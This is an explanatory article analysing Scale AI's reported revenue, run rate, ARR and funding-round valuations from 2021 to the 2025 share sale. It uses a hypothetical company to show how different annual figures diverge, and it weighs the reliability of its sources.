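# Scale AI's Revenue and Valuation Before the Meta Deal, 2021 to 2025

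## What Scale AI sold and what its reported figures measure

Scale AI is a San Francisco company that sells labelled data and related services to organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence. Data labelling means paying people to tag, write, rank or correct the material an AI model learns from. Alexandr Wang, a 19-year-old who had dropped out of MIT, and Lucy Guo founded the company in 2016 at Y Combinator, a programme that backs very young start-ups. Guo left in 2018. Wang ran the company until June 2025, when Meta bought 49% of it and hired him. Scale AI was private throughout and published no audited accounts.

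Scale AI's early customers were developing self-driving cars. Firms such as Cruise and Waymo had many camera and sensor recordings, and Scale AI's workers marked the pedestrians, lanes and other vehicles in them so that driving models could learn from them. In 2019 Scale AI began working with OpenAI on GPT-2, an early language model, and its language model business later outgrew its self-driving business. For language models, workers write good answers to questions or rank several answers that a model has produced, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they wrote or preferred. Developers call the ranking method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). By May 2024, spending on generative AI drove about 90% of the company's business, according to *Scale AI secures $1B funding at $14B valuation* (Goldman, 2024), a Fortune article based on an interview with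 Wang.

The company also sells software and testing. *Scale AI*, a profile by Sawhney, Maini and Burch for the investment firm Contrary, describes Donovan, a program that lets US government staff ask questions about their own documents and maps. The profile also describes a platform on which businesses build applications from their private data, and a service that tests models for accuracy and safety.

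Scale AI makes money on labelling by charging customers more than it pays the contractors who do the work. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, reports in *Scale AI* that self-serve customers pay 2 cents per image plus 6 cents per annotation, while large customers get a discount for committing to a yearly volume. Scale AI recruits many of its contractors through two subsidiaries, Remotasks and Outlier. Remotasks, which Scale AI describes in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023) as a platform supporting its data annotation, used workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines. Outlier recruits lawyers, scientists, writers and other specialists for work on language models, and Goldman found job listings there at about $30 to $60 an hour.

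Gross profit is revenue minus the direct cost of the work, here mostly contractors' pay, and gross margin is that profit as a share of revenue. Sacra puts Scale AI's margin at over 50%. Sawhney and colleagues put it at 50% to 60%, compared with an average of 75% for software companies. Scale AI's margin is lower because it has to pay someone for each new batch of labels, while a software company can sell the same program again at little cost. At a 50% margin, Scale AI would charge $80 for an hour of work that pays an expert $40. Its revenue could therefore rise when it moved to higher-paid workers, even if customers bought no more hours.

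Revenue could also fall quickly, because customers who pay by the task can order fewer tasks. This does the most damage when customer concentration is high, meaning a few buyers account for much of the revenue.

### One business, several annual figures

Larkfield, a hypothetical labelling company, has sales of $2 million in January and adds $1 million every month, reaching $13 million in December. It pays half of its revenue to contractors. Of December's sales, $9 million comes from contracts that will continue and $4 million from one-off projects. During the year, customers sign contracts for $240 million of work, much of which Larkfield will do the following year or later.

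| Measure | How to work it out | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Sales for work delivered, January to December | $90 million |
| Run rate | December's sales times twelve | $156 million |
| Annual recurring revenue (ARR), strictly defined | December's sales from continuing contracts times twelve | $108 million |
| Bookings | Value of all contracts signed in the year | $240 million |
| Gross profit | Revenue minus contractors' pay | $45 million |

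Larkfield's chief executive could truthfully tell one reporter $90 million, another $156 million and a third $240 million about the same twelve months. Revenue and run rate differ because sales grew during the year; if sales had stayed flat, the two would be equal. Doubling a half-year figure, by contrast, understates a growing company's annual revenue. Larkfield took in $27 million from January to June, which doubles to $54 million, but its revenue for the full year was $90 million.

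ARR is the most troublesome of these figures. It comes from subscription software, where companies usually calculate it by multiplying the past month's subscription revenue by twelve (Palazzolo, *AI Startups’ Revenue Disclosures Get Worse*). *Founders are using creative accounting to boost lofty ‘ARR’* (Garfinkle, 2025) reports that software companies once kept ARR clearly separate from signed contracts and from revenue already earned, and that 80% to 90% of the signed value typically became ARR. AI start-ups now follow those conventions less strictly. Six venture capitalists told Garfinkle that founders were including trials, one-time deals and contracts that had not yet started. One founder's $325,000 of ARR was based on a two-week trial.

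Garfinkle was writing about young AI companies in general and did not use Scale AI as an example. But ARR is still an awkward term for Scale AI's business, because most of what it sold was piecework, not subscriptions. Goldman described the company's ARR as money that businesses pay for its services "over extended periods of time", which would cover payments from almost any repeat customer. It is safest to read Scale AI's ARR as close to a run rate.

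Run rate, actual revenue and the amount a company keeps after paying contractors can differ widely in this business. The chief executive of Mercor, a younger rival that supplies experts to the same AI developers, said in mid-2026 that its run rate had passed $2 billion. Yet Hornstein reports in *Venture’s AI Fever Goes Nuclear* that Mercor's actual gross revenue for the first half of that year was $614 million, or about $1.2 billion annualized. The $2 billion is also a gross figure. Contractors take 60% to 70% of what Mercor bills, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*, which leaves the company about $600 million to $800 million. Scale AI's revenue is probably gross too, because a margin of 50% to 60% makes sense only if revenue includes contractors' pay, which is then deducted as a cost.

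### What a valuation counts

A private company has a share price only when somebody buys shares. Investors and journalists calculate its post-money valuation by multiplying the price per share in the latest round of investment by the total number of shares, including the new ones. For the May 2024 round, Notice.co's *Scale AI Report* (2024), which takes its share data from corporate filings, lists a price of $14.5455 and 962.5 million shares, which comes to $14.0 billion. Scale AI's own figure of $13.8 billion would fit about 949 million shares at that price, so the two counts probably treat some shares differently. The new class of shares in that round numbered at most 49.1 million, about 5% of the total, and nobody offered $14 billion for the whole company.

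People value a whole private company at the share price from its latest funding round because that is the only recent price at which anyone has invested. A listed company's market value is calculated the same way, and only a small fraction of its shares trade on a given day. But a listed company's price comes from many buyers and sellers trading identical shares, while the price in a private round comes from a single negotiation, and the company's shares are not all identical.

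Investors in a funding round normally buy preferred shares, while founders and employees mostly hold common shares. Scale AI's preferred shares carry a 1x liquidation preference. If someone buys the company, a preferred holder can either take back the original price before common holders get anything, or convert to common shares and split the proceeds with them. In Notice.co's example of a $13.2 billion sale, the 2024 investors would take back their $14.55 a share, and everyone else would get $13.68. The gap widens as the sale price falls. On the same terms, and with no debt, a $5 billion sale would still return $14.55 a share to the 2024 investors but leave about $4.50 for each common share.

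A post-money valuation prices every share as if it had the newest investors' protection. In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) used the legal terms of 135 US private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion to value each class of share separately. They estimated that the reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value and that common shares were overvalued by 56%.

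Applying the average overstatement to Scale AI would be wrong, because part of that average comes from strong terms, such as the right of recent investors to be paid before all others, which 30% of the companies had granted. Notice.co shows all of Scale AI's preferred shares ranking equally, so its overstatement may well have been smaller.

US companies commission appraisals of their common shares for tax purposes, and users of Notice.co have shared a few of Scale AI's, which provide rough evidence of what its common shares were worth. One from May 2021 is $3.25 a share, a month after the company announced a round at $9.37. These figures need to be treated with caution because the March 2021 appraisal is higher, at $4.41, even though the price of preferred shares nearly doubled with the April round.

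Share sales also differ in who receives the money. Buyers of primary shares, which are newly issued, pay the company, while buyers of secondary shares pay existing holders. A tender offer is a secondary sale that a company organises for its employees and other holders at a set price. A headline such as "raises $1 billion" can hide the difference between primary and secondary shares. *Scale's Series F* (2024), Scale AI's announcement of its 2024 round, describes the round as "a mix of primary and secondary" but gives no split. A secondary sale can also set a valuation for the whole company when only a very small part of its stock is sold. The spring 2025 share sale, at a valuation of about $25 billion, covered some $150 million of stock, or 0.6% of the company.

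The revenue multiple is the valuation divided by a yearly revenue figure, so it means little unless the reader knows which figure was used and for which year. If investors valued Larkfield at $1.8 billion, the multiple would be 20 times its revenue, 11.5 times its run rate or 7.5 times its bookings.

### Where the figures come from

KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020) explains that the US Securities and Exchange Commission generally expects a listed company that publishes its own measure to define it, explain how it is calculated and say why it is useful to investors. Such disclosures would have clarified much of what Scale AI's figures measure, but the guidance does not cover private companies, and Garfinkle notes that their investors do not necessarily audit them either. That leaves four kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

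The best sources for past revenue are documents that Scale AI showed to investors and that reporters later saw. The Information, a technology news site, based its 2024 figure on such documents. They give the result for a finished year, and US law forbids misleading buyers of shares even in a private sale. The 2024 figure was also about 15% below what the company had told investors to expect, and a seller has little reason to invent a shortfall. Still, the company wrote the documents itself, and the public has only the reporters' account of them.

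Executives' on-the-record statements come next. The speaker can be held to them, but they tend to be forecasts or to use loose terms. When Wang told Goldman in 2024 that he expected a profit by the end of the year, Scale would not say whether he meant profit under generally accepted accounting principles, the standard US rules, or a version that left out certain expenses. Such statements are much better evidence for a valuation, because it is a term of a deal the company has just signed.

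Figures from unnamed sources are harder to assess. The Information relied on "people familiar with the figures" for Scale AI's sales in the first half of 2024. A reader cannot tell whether such people had recently read the accounts or owned shares and wanted a higher price. Their figures are most useful when a document later confirms them.

Estimates from research firms and databases are the least reliable figures, though they circulate the most widely. For 2022, Techleap's *Scale*, an entry in a Dutch start-up database, gives revenue of $101 million, while Sacra's *Scale* gives about $290 million. For 2024, Sacra's company profile lists revenue of $950 million, and its data page, *Scale AI*, lists ARR of $1.5 billion. The two 2024 figures may not conflict, given how rapid growth affected Larkfield's figures. But the profile also dates the $13.8 billion round to 2023, a year too early, and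 Sawhney and colleagues, who repeat the $1.5 billion figure, call it an "unverified estimate". Such estimates are useful where nothing better exists, but documented figures should take precedence.

The valuations are more reliable than the revenue figures. Fortune (2021) reported the April 2021 valuation on the day it was announced, and Scale AI published the May 2024 valuation itself. The spring 2025 valuation is less certain because it comes from press reports about a sale that was nearly final.

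| Date | Event | Headline valuation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Funding round | $3.5 billion | Notice.co |
| April 2021 | Funding round | $7.3 billion | Fortune |
| May 2024 | Funding round | $13.8 billion | Scale AI |
| Spring 2025 | Sale of existing shares, in preparation | about $25 billion | The Information |
| June 2025 | Meta's purchase of 49% | over $29 billion | Sawhney and colleagues |

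## From $7.3 billion in 2021 to $13.8 billion in 2024

### The April 2021 round

On April 13, 2021, Scale AI announced that it had raised $325 million at a valuation of $7.3 billion. The investment firms Dragoneer, Greenoaks Capital and Tiger Global led the round. Scale's valuation had more than doubled in about four months, from $3.5 billion in December 2020, when it raised $155 million.

Wang said at the time that Scale AI was on track to earn $100 million of revenue in a twelve-month period and that sales had doubled in the past year (Kahn, 2021, *Data-labeling company Scale AI valued at $7.3 billion with new funding*). The $7.3 billion valuation was 73 times that revenue figure, but "on track" could describe a run rate or a forecast. If $100 million was the run rate and sales were doubling steadily each year, revenue was about $72 million over the previous twelve months and would be about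 $144 million over the next twelve. The valuation would then be about 100 times past revenue or 50 times future revenue.

All of these multiples are very high and make sense only as a bet on growth, which Scale AI had already shown. *How Alexandr Wang Turned An Army Of Clickworkers*, a Forbes cover story (Cai, 2023), reports that revenue was still under $3 million in August 2018. A pitch deck from June 2019 showed it on track to pass $40 million a year, including more than $10 million from Apple's self-driving unit.

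The 2021 investors were also betting that companies of every kind would need labelled data. *Scale AI's Series E* (Wang, 2021) lists customers in finance (PayPal, Square, Brex), retail (Etsy), logistics (Flexport) and government (the US Air Force), alongside carmakers such as General Motors. The list leaves out OpenAI, which Scale AI had worked with since 2019, and the work that would justify the 2024 valuation was hardly part of the case for investing in 2021.

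### The slump of 2022

Scale's self-driving work weakened first. Asplund's *Scale at $760M ARR*, a research note for Sacra, dates the decline to the middle of 2022 and links it to cutbacks at Cruise, Argo AI, Lyft and Uber. But Uber and Lyft had sold their self-driving units by the summer of 2021, Argo AI closed in October 2022, and Cruise suspended operations a year later, so orders probably fell more gradually than Asplund suggests.

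In January 2023 Wang cut 20% of Scale AI's staff, or about 140 people based on VentureBeat's figure of 700 employees. Wang's explanation, in a notice that Scale AI published, differed from Asplund's. He wrote that he had hired on the assumption that the growth of 2021 and 2022 would continue, and that customers in e-commerce and consumer technology were now going through "a painful market correction". He did not mention self-driving cars. Both accounts may be right, since Scale AI had customers in all of these industries.

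Revenue held up for a while after sentiment worsened. Scale AI told Forbes that it took in $250 million in 2022, two and a half times the figure Wang gave in 2021. Revenue seems to have dipped afterwards. The Information later reported that sales in the first half of 2024 had nearly quadrupled from a year earlier, to almost $400 million. That puts sales in the first half of 2023 at slightly over $100 million, less than half of what the company said it earned in all of 2022.

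The price of existing shares fell much further. Notice.co, which uses an algorithm to estimate prices from secondary trades and other data, valued the company at $4.45 billion for 2022, 39% below the 2021 round. Cai found a similar discount of 42% in April 2023, which implies a valuation of about $4.2 billion. Scale AI disputed the secondary prices, arguing that Wang's 15% stake was worth closer to $890 million than the $630 million they implied, but even $890 million implies a company valuation of only $5.9 billion.

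Part of the discount may arise because secondary buyers often get common shares, which lack a liquidation preference. Notice.co's report adds that Scale AI did not allow direct transfers of common stock, so outsiders had to buy in through intermediaries, which would also lower the price. But the appraisals that Notice.co's users shared were for common shares at both dates, and they fell by a similar amount, from $3.25 in May 2021 to $2.01 in August 2022, or 38%.

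Buyers were valuing the company at $4.45 billion, or about 18 times its 2022 revenue, compared with 73 times revenue in April 2021. Revenue had grown by 150% in between. Scale AI raised no new round in 2022 or 2023, so its official valuation stayed at $7.3 billion, and articles kept using that figure.

### The turn to language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors put large sums into companies that wanted to build similar systems. Asplund counts $18 billion invested in developers of large models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, in 2023. Those developers needed people to write and rank answers, and Scale AI already had the workforce and had worked with OpenAI for several years. Cohere used Scale AI as its main supplier of custom data, and its chief executive told Forbes that human-annotated data was "extraordinarily impactful" for a model's performance.

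The new customers were harder to please than the old ones. Three engineering leaders at AI start-ups told Cai in confidence that they doubted the quality of Scale AI's data, and one said the labellers' poor English had hurt a text model. OpenAI used Scale AI's workers but managed the data with its own software. Such complaints help explain why Scale AI moved towards better-paid specialists. Many workers on Remotasks earned less than $1 an hour, a small fraction of what Outlier offered its specialists.

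Goldman reports that Scale's ARR tripled in 2023, though Wang would not disclose the amount. Revenue for that year was about $335 million, far below Sacra's ARR estimate of $760 million. Notice.co's estimate of Scale's valuation on the secondary market recovered to $7.91 billion in 2023, slightly above the valuation in the 2021 round.

Generative AI made up about 90% of Scale's business by May 2024, and revenue from the older lines had probably fallen in absolute terms as well as in share. Ten percent of the almost $400 million in revenue for the first half of 2024 is about $40 million, or $80 million a year, for self-driving, government and everything else. That is less than those lines brought in during 2022, unless language models already made up about two-thirds of that year's $250 million in revenue. The 2024 investors were therefore buying into a different business from the one Dragoneer,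 Greenoaks and Tiger Global had backed.

### The May 2024 round

Accel, a venture capital firm, had backed Scale AI since 2016. In the spring of 2024, it was in talks to lead a round at a valuation of about $13 billion, and The Information reported that the deal would let Accel keep a large share of the company. On May 21, Scale AI announced the round, which raised $1 billion at a valuation of $13.8 billion, 89% above its 2021 valuation.

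Most of the earlier investors took part again, including Tiger Global, Greenoaks, Index Ventures, Founders Fund and the chipmaker Nvidia. New investors included Amazon, Meta and the venture arms of Intel, AMD, Cisco and ServiceNow. Meta had also bought data from Scale AI since 2019, and SiliconANGLE's *AI training data provider Scale AI closes $1B round at $13.8B valuation* (2024) describes Nvidia as a customer.

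A customer that invests in its supplier may accept a high price to keep the supplier healthy, but Meta's investment was too small for this to matter much. *Inside the rise of Alexandr Wang and Meta’s $14 billion bet* (Goldman and Garfinkle, 2025) reports that Meta bought half a million shares. At Notice.co's price of $14.55, they would have cost about $7 million, less than 1% of the round.

Accel first invested $4.5 million, and Notice.co lists a class of 139 million shares that raised exactly that amount. If Accel bought all of them and kept them, they were worth about $2 billion at the 2024 price, so a high valuation also raised the paper value of its existing stake. But Accel had followed the company for eight years and knew its accounts better than a newcomer could.

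Notice.co's data hints at how the $1 billion was split between primary and secondary shares. At the round's price, the new class of shares would have raised at most $714 million. If Scale issued no other new stock, at least $286 million went to existing shareholders who sold.

When the round was announced, Wang told Goldman that ARR would reach $1.4 billion by the end of 2024 and that the company expected to be profitable by then. Early in 2024, Scale AI had told investors to expect more than $1 billion of revenue that year, according to The Information's *Scale AI Missed Revenue and Profit Targets Ahead of Share Sale*; actual revenue was about $870 million. How expensive the round looks depends heavily on which of these figures the valuation is compared with.

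| Valuation | Yearly figure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| $7.3 billion, April 2021 | $100 million, "on track" in twelve months | 73 |
| $4.45 billion, 2022 secondary estimate | $250 million, 2022 revenue | 18 |
| $13.8 billion, May 2024 | $335 million, 2023 revenue | 41 |
| $13.8 billion, May 2024 | $760 million, Sacra's estimate of 2023 ARR | 18 |
| $13.8 billion, May 2024 | over $1 billion, 2024 revenue forecast | under 14 |
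| $13.8 billion, May 2024 | $1.4 billion, forecast ARR for the end of 2024 | 10 |

### What a 2021 share was worth in 2024

The valuation rose by about 90% between the two rounds, but the share price rose by only 55%, or about 15% a year. The data vendor Notice.co lists a price of $9.3682 per share for the 2021 round and $14.5455 for the 2024 round.

The difference comes from the number of shares, which is each valuation divided by its price:

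- 2021: $7.3 billion ÷ $9.3682 = 779 million shares
- 2024: $14.0 billion ÷ $14.5455 = 962 million shares

The number of shares grew by nearly a quarter, since the share price rose 1.55-fold and the valuation 1.92-fold (1.55 × 1.235 = 1.92). The increase is 22% using Scale AI's own valuation of $13.8 billion instead of Notice.co's rounded $14.0 billion. Someone who owned 1% of the company in 2021 and bought no more shares would have owned about 0.8% in 2024.

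New investors account for only a small part of the growth in share count. The 2024 round created at most 49 million of the roughly 170 to 183 million added shares. Most of the rest were probably stock for employees, though the two valuations may also have differed in whether they counted options and shares reserved for future hires.

The result depends on Notice.co's prices, and the 2021 price matches Scale AI's announcement. Notice.co lists 34,691,825 shares in the 2021 share class, and multiplying them by $9.3682 gives $325.0 million, the amount Scale AI announced. The 2024 price is harder to check because the announced $1 billion included both new and existing shares. Notice.co's total of 962.5 million shares doesn't help, because it appears to have been calculated by dividing the rounded valuation by the price. Multiplying that total by the price gives $14.0 billion almost to the dollar.

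### Whether $13.8 billion was too much

In July 2024 Cory Weinberg of The Information argued in *The Fuzzy Math Behind Scale AI's Valuation* that the $13.8 billion valuation was "almost certainly too high, whichever formula you use". Weinberg's main evidence was that investors had paid more than 25 times the gross profit Scale AI expected for 2024. That multiple implies an expected gross profit of at most about $550 million and, with expected revenue of more than $1 billion, a gross margin of at most about 55%.

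Weinberg compared Scale AI with Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data and expected a gross margin of 78%. Scale AI's margin was 55% at best, so its revenue multiple would have been about 30% lower than Databricks' if investors had valued a dollar of gross profit equally at both companies. Instead, Scale AI's multiple was higher. The Information's email introducing the article says Databricks had the lower valuation, which must mean a lower multiple, because Weinberg reports in *Inside Databricks’ Contrarian Playbook* that Databricks was about to raise money at a $43 billion valuation, well above Scale AI's.

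The quality of the revenue was also open to question. Weinberg described the work as low-end jobs that developers such as Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI did not want to do themselves. Few companies train models as large as theirs, so losing one as a customer would hurt Scale AI. Rivals had been making a related point for some time. Manu Sharma, a co-founder of Labelbox, told Forbes that Scale AI was no different from any outsourcing company, and Kevin Guo, a co-founder of Hive, called labelling a commodity in which competition "comes down to price really quickly". Both had an interest in criticizing Scale AI because they competed with it or had done so in the past.

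If they were right, Databricks was too generous a comparison. Asplund compared Scale AI with TELUS, a Canadian telecoms group with a labelling subsidiary. TELUS had a gross margin of about 35% and traded at 1.7 times its expected revenue, or about 5 times its gross profit. At that multiple of gross profit, Scale AI would have been worth less than $3 billion. This comparison is harsh, because most of TELUS's business is telephones and broadband and its revenue was growing by less than 3% a year.

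Scale AI's past margins partly support the critics. According to the 2019 pitch deck, gross margin fell from about 65% in early 2018 to nearly 30% by the end of the year, because demand exceeded what the company's own workforce could handle and it had to hire through outside agencies. Margin recovered to 69% by mid-2019, after Scale AI had trained thousands of its own labellers in Southeast Asia and Africa. Its margin depends on finding enough cheap labour, and in 2024 it was moving to workers who cost more.

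A lower margin can still produce more gross profit per hour. At a 69% margin, an hour of work that costs $1 sells for $3.23 and leaves a gross profit of $2.23. At a 50% margin, a specialist's hour that costs $40 sells for $80 and leaves $40. Scale AI could therefore earn far more per hour from specialists, as long as customers kept buying their time.

A multiple of one year's gross profit doesn't account for growth, which was part of the investors' case. DFJ Growth, one of the new investors, wrote in *Scale AI: The Data Foundry for AI* that the company had shown "exceptional growth at significant revenue scale", and Wang said revenue was growing by 200% a year. For the multiple to fall from 25 to 10 at the same valuation, gross profit had to reach $1.38 billion. At a 55% margin, that takes about $2.5 billion of revenue, which a company tripling its sales from $1 billion would pass within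 a year. If revenue had only doubled and then stopped growing, 10 times gross profit would have valued the company at $11 billion, and the 2024 investors would have overpaid.

So the growth had to last, and that depended on AI developers needing more and more human work. Scale AI argued in its announcement that the need for data rises exponentially as models get bigger. Wang said in the press release that the industry should not run short of data on the way to "GPT-10". But a model can be trained on more data without more human work. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, published in September 2024 in the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, described two opposing trends. More laboratories were training on human feedback, but more were also replacing people with synthetic data, meaning text that another model writes. Asplund called this replacement the most serious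 long-term threat to Scale AI, because language models were approaching human quality on labelling tasks and worked 20 times as fast. Wang told Goldman that synthetic data would still need experts to verify it. That is plausible for the hardest material, but it doesn't show that total paid hours would keep rising.

With a software company's gross margin of 75%, Scale AI would need only $1.84 billion of revenue to reach the same $1.38 billion of gross profit. DFJ Growth pointed to two software products, Donovan and the platform for business applications, and described a "data flywheel" in which labelling work would supply datasets and applications that the company could sell to others. Wang also expected model testing to become a key part of the business within a year or two. None of the investors said how much the software was earning in 2024, but an overall margin of 55% or less suggests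 it was not much.

The buyers of new shares also had less to lose than the headline price suggests, because they had a liquidation preference. Notice.co puts the total preferences of all investors at $1.32 billion, so, setting debt aside, Scale AI could have lost 90% of its value and the 2024 investors would still have got their money back in a sale. They could reasonably pay $14.55 a share without believing that the whole company was worth $13.8 billion. The protection would normally end if the company went public, because preferred shares usually convert to common stock then.

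## The 2024 revenue, the $2 billion projection and the $25 billion share sale

Scale AI's revenue nearly quadrupled in the first half of 2024, to almost $400 million. Its full-year revenue, which The Information took from investor documents, was about $870 million. That was some 15% below the company's goal, which implies a goal of about $1.02 billion. Scale AI took in about $470 million in the second half of the year, when it needed about $620 million to reach that goal.

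The company also missed its profit target, but the size of the loss is poorly documented. TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, says Scale AI was unprofitable in 2024 but had roughly $1 billion in cash. Henry's newsletter article *How Edwin Chen Built a $1B+ ARR AI Company in 5 years* (2025) puts the loss at $150 million a year but names no source. At a gross margin of 50% to 60%, that loss would mean Scale AI spent $585 million to $670 million on everything except contractors, or $420,000 to $480,000 for each of the roughly 1,400 employees it had in mid-2025. That is believable for a San Francisco company that pays partly in stock, but it doesn't confirm the $150 million figure.

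Scale AI's head of communications, Joe Osborne, gave a more positive account in April 2025, saying that revenue had grown 160% in 2024 and that the company had "secured more than $1.5 billion in new business". *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the investment firm BOND, quotes the statement. New business normally means bookings, so some of that work may fall in later years.

The remaining figures come from one unnamed person. Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI Expects to More Than Double Sales to $2 Billion* (2025), published on April 2, cites this person as saying that Scale had revenue of about $870 million in 2024, reached a run rate of $1.5 billion by the end of that year and expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025. The documents later confirmed the 2024 revenue figure, so the person evidently had good access to the company's figures. Nobody has confirmed the run rate or explained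 how Scale AI calculated it.

| Figure | Amount | Source | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first half of 2024 | almost $400 million | The Information, unnamed people | 2024 |
| Revenue, 2024 | about $870 million | The Information, documents | April 2025 |
| Revenue growth, 2024 | 160% | Osborne, quoted by BOND | April 2025 |
| New business, 2024 | over $1.5 billion | Osborne, quoted by BOND | April 2025 |
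| Run rate, end of 2024 | $1.5 billion | Bloomberg Law, one unnamed person | April 2025 |
| Expected revenue, 2025 | $2 billion | Bloomberg Law, one unnamed person | April 2025 |

### Growth by half-year

Osborne's growth rate of 160% means 2024 revenue was 2.6 times 2023 revenue, so $870 million in 2024 implies about $335 million in 2023. BOND publishes the same number and labels it an estimate. TWiST Ticker's *Scale AI fell short of expectations*, a newsletter item about The Information's article, gives growth of 2.5 times, which would make 2023 revenue $348 million. The difference is probably due to rounding.

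First-half revenue was $400 million in 2024 and a quarter of that, $100 million, in 2023. Subtracting each figure from that year's total gives the second-half revenue.

| Period | Revenue | Average per month | Growth on previous half |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $100 million | $17 million | |
| Second half of 2023 | $235 million | $39 million | 135% |
| First half of 2024 | $400 million | $67 million | 70% |
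| Second half of 2024 | $470 million | $78 million | 18% |

Growth slowed sharply in late 2024 and may have nearly stopped. If sales rose steadily from autumn 2023 to June 2024, they had reached about $78 million a month by June, which was also the monthly average for the second half of 2024.

The revenue figures are rounded, so the exact growth rates are uncertain. If "almost $400 million" meant $380 million, second-half revenue was $490 million, up 29% from the first half. That would still be less than half the growth rate of the previous six months. A bigger risk is that the half-year and full-year figures may have been calculated differently, since the first came from unnamed people and the second from documents.

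### The $1.5 billion run rate

A run rate of $1.5 billion means sales of $125 million a month, but Scale AI averaged $78 million a month in the second half of 2024. If monthly sales had climbed steadily to $125 million in December, they would have had to start at about $32 million in July, less than half the monthly average for January to June, to produce that $78 million average.

Three figures conflict, although any two of them are compatible: almost $400 million by June, $870 million for the year and $125 million in December. If sales had climbed steadily from $80 million in July to $125 million in December, for example, the year's total would have been about $1.02 billion. So $1.5 billion is roughly the run rate Scale AI would have had if it had met its revenue goal, and is close to the $1.4 billion of ARR that Wang had forecast to Fortune (2024).

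No source explains the mismatch, so what follows is inference. Sales may have surged in December. Sales of $69 million a month from July to November and $125 million in December would fit all three figures. A large project finished in December could explain the jump, though multiplying that month's sales by twelve would then be a poor guide to the following year's revenue. An earlier figure makes the surge harder to believe. According to Sacra, Scale AI reported "nearly $1B" of ARR at the end of August 2024, or about $83 million a month. If July's sales matched the first-half average, monthly sales would have had to drop to about $65 million from September to November before almost doubling in December.

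Scale AI may instead have counted signed contracts. Osborne's figure for new business and Bloomberg's run rate are both about $1.5 billion, and both appeared in April 2025. Someone could have described the value of contracts signed during 2024, many of them for work still to come, as an annualized rate. Garfinkle found AI founders doing much the same with annual recurring revenue (ARR).

The first-half figure could also be too high. If sales started at $36 million in January and grew 12% every month, they would reach $125 million in December and total $870 million for the year, which would also be consistent with the ARR reported for August. But they would total only about $290 million through June, so The Information's sources would have overstated first-half sales by more than a third.

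Counting contracts is the most likely of these explanations because it accounts for the same number appearing under two names without requiring anyone's revenue figure to be wrong. Either way, $1.5 billion is weak evidence of what customers were paying each month at the end of 2024.

### Sacra's estimates and the lifetime total

Sacra's figures for Scale AI are much higher than the company's revenue, mainly because Sacra estimates ARR. Sacra's *Scale Reaches $760M ARR via LLMs* gives $215 million for 2022, $760 million for 2023 and $1.5 billion for 2024. The 2022 figure doesn't fit Sacra's growth rates for 2023. Sacra puts ARR growth that year at 158% in one sentence and 162% in another, which would put 2022 ARR at $290 million to $295 million.

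The $760 million could be roughly right as an annual rate at the end of 2023. It equals $63 million a month. Sales averaged $39 million a month in the second half of 2023, so if they rose steadily to $63 million in December, they started at about $15 million in July, close to the $17 million average of the previous six months. But $760 million is probably a little high, because sales averaged $67 million a month in early 2024 and would have hardly grown since December. A smoother path through the half-year figures gives about $50 million in December, or $600 million a year.

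The $760 million figure cannot be revenue for 2023 if the company's account is right, because revenue would then have grown by only 14% in 2024, not the 160% that Osborne gave. Sacra's company profile still treats the figure as revenue and divides the $13.8 billion valuation by it, which gives a multiple of 18.1 instead of 41.

Scale AI later told Forbes that it had brought in $2.5 billion over its whole history, including $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025 (Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026)). If 2023 revenue had been $760 million, those three years would add up to about $2.6 billion, more than the company's stated total even before counting revenue from 2016 to 2022.

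With $335 million for 2023, about $300 million is left for the first seven years. That is possible but tight, because Scale AI said it took in $250 million in 2022. This leaves about $50 million for all earlier years, although Wang said in April 2021 that the company was on track for $100 million in a twelve-month period. Rounding could explain part of the gap, since $2.5 billion might mean $2.54 billion. Or the $250 million for 2022 may have been a run rate or a count of contracts, in which case revenue fell less in early 2023 than the reported figures suggest.

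### Where the $2 billion came from

Bloomberg's unnamed source said Scale AI expected revenue of $2 billion in 2025, 130% more than in 2024. How ambitious that projection was depends on the disputed run rate. Starting from $125 million a month, monthly sales had to rise steadily to about $200 million by December 2025 to total $2 billion for the year. Starting from the late-2024 average of $78 million, they had to reach about $240 million, three times the starting level.

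Investors could also consider Scale AI's 2024 forecast, which it missed by 15% even though demand for its work was booming. A miss of the same percentage in 2025 would have meant revenue of $1.7 billion.

The projection nevertheless spread without its qualifications. In June 2025, as news of Meta's investment broke, Newcomer's *Wang Sells But Keeps Control of Scale AI* still gave $2 billion as the revenue the company "has been expected to reach" that year. The company database Latka lists $2 billion as Scale AI's actual annual revenue as of November 2025, citing Wikipedia. It also lists Sacra's $760 million of ARR as revenue for 2023. Its chart therefore implies growth of 14% in 2024 and 130% in 2025, while the company's own figures show 160% and about 15%.

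### The share sale at $25 billion

On March 28, 2025, a few days before the $2 billion projection, Business Insider reported that Scale AI was seeking a valuation of up to $25 billion in a tender offer, with the terms still under discussion (Reuters' *Scale AI seeking valuation as high as $25 billion* (2025)). By late April, according to The Information, the sale of about $150 million of stock was "close to finalizing". Early employees and investors would sell, mostly to existing investors.

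The $25 billion valuation would have been 81% higher than that of the May 2024 round. Based on Notice.co's 2024 share count, it would have been equivalent to about $26 a share, compared with $14.55 in the 2024 round.

| $25 billion divided by | Amount | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 revenue | $870 million | 29 |
| Revenue for the second half of 2024, doubled | $940 million | 27 |
| Run rate at the end of 2024 | $1.5 billion | 17 |
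| Expected 2025 revenue | $2 billion | 12.5 |

The buyers apparently based the price on expected revenue for 2025. They paid 12.5 times that year's forecast, slightly less than the multiple of just under 14 that investors had paid in May 2024 on the 2024 forecast. Because the forecast had nearly doubled, the valuation could rise by 81% without a higher multiple. The price therefore looks consistent with the earlier one, but it rests on a projection from a company that had just missed its last one. If revenue had stayed at its late-2024 level, the buyers would have been paying 27 times revenue for a business with a gross margin of 50% to 60%.

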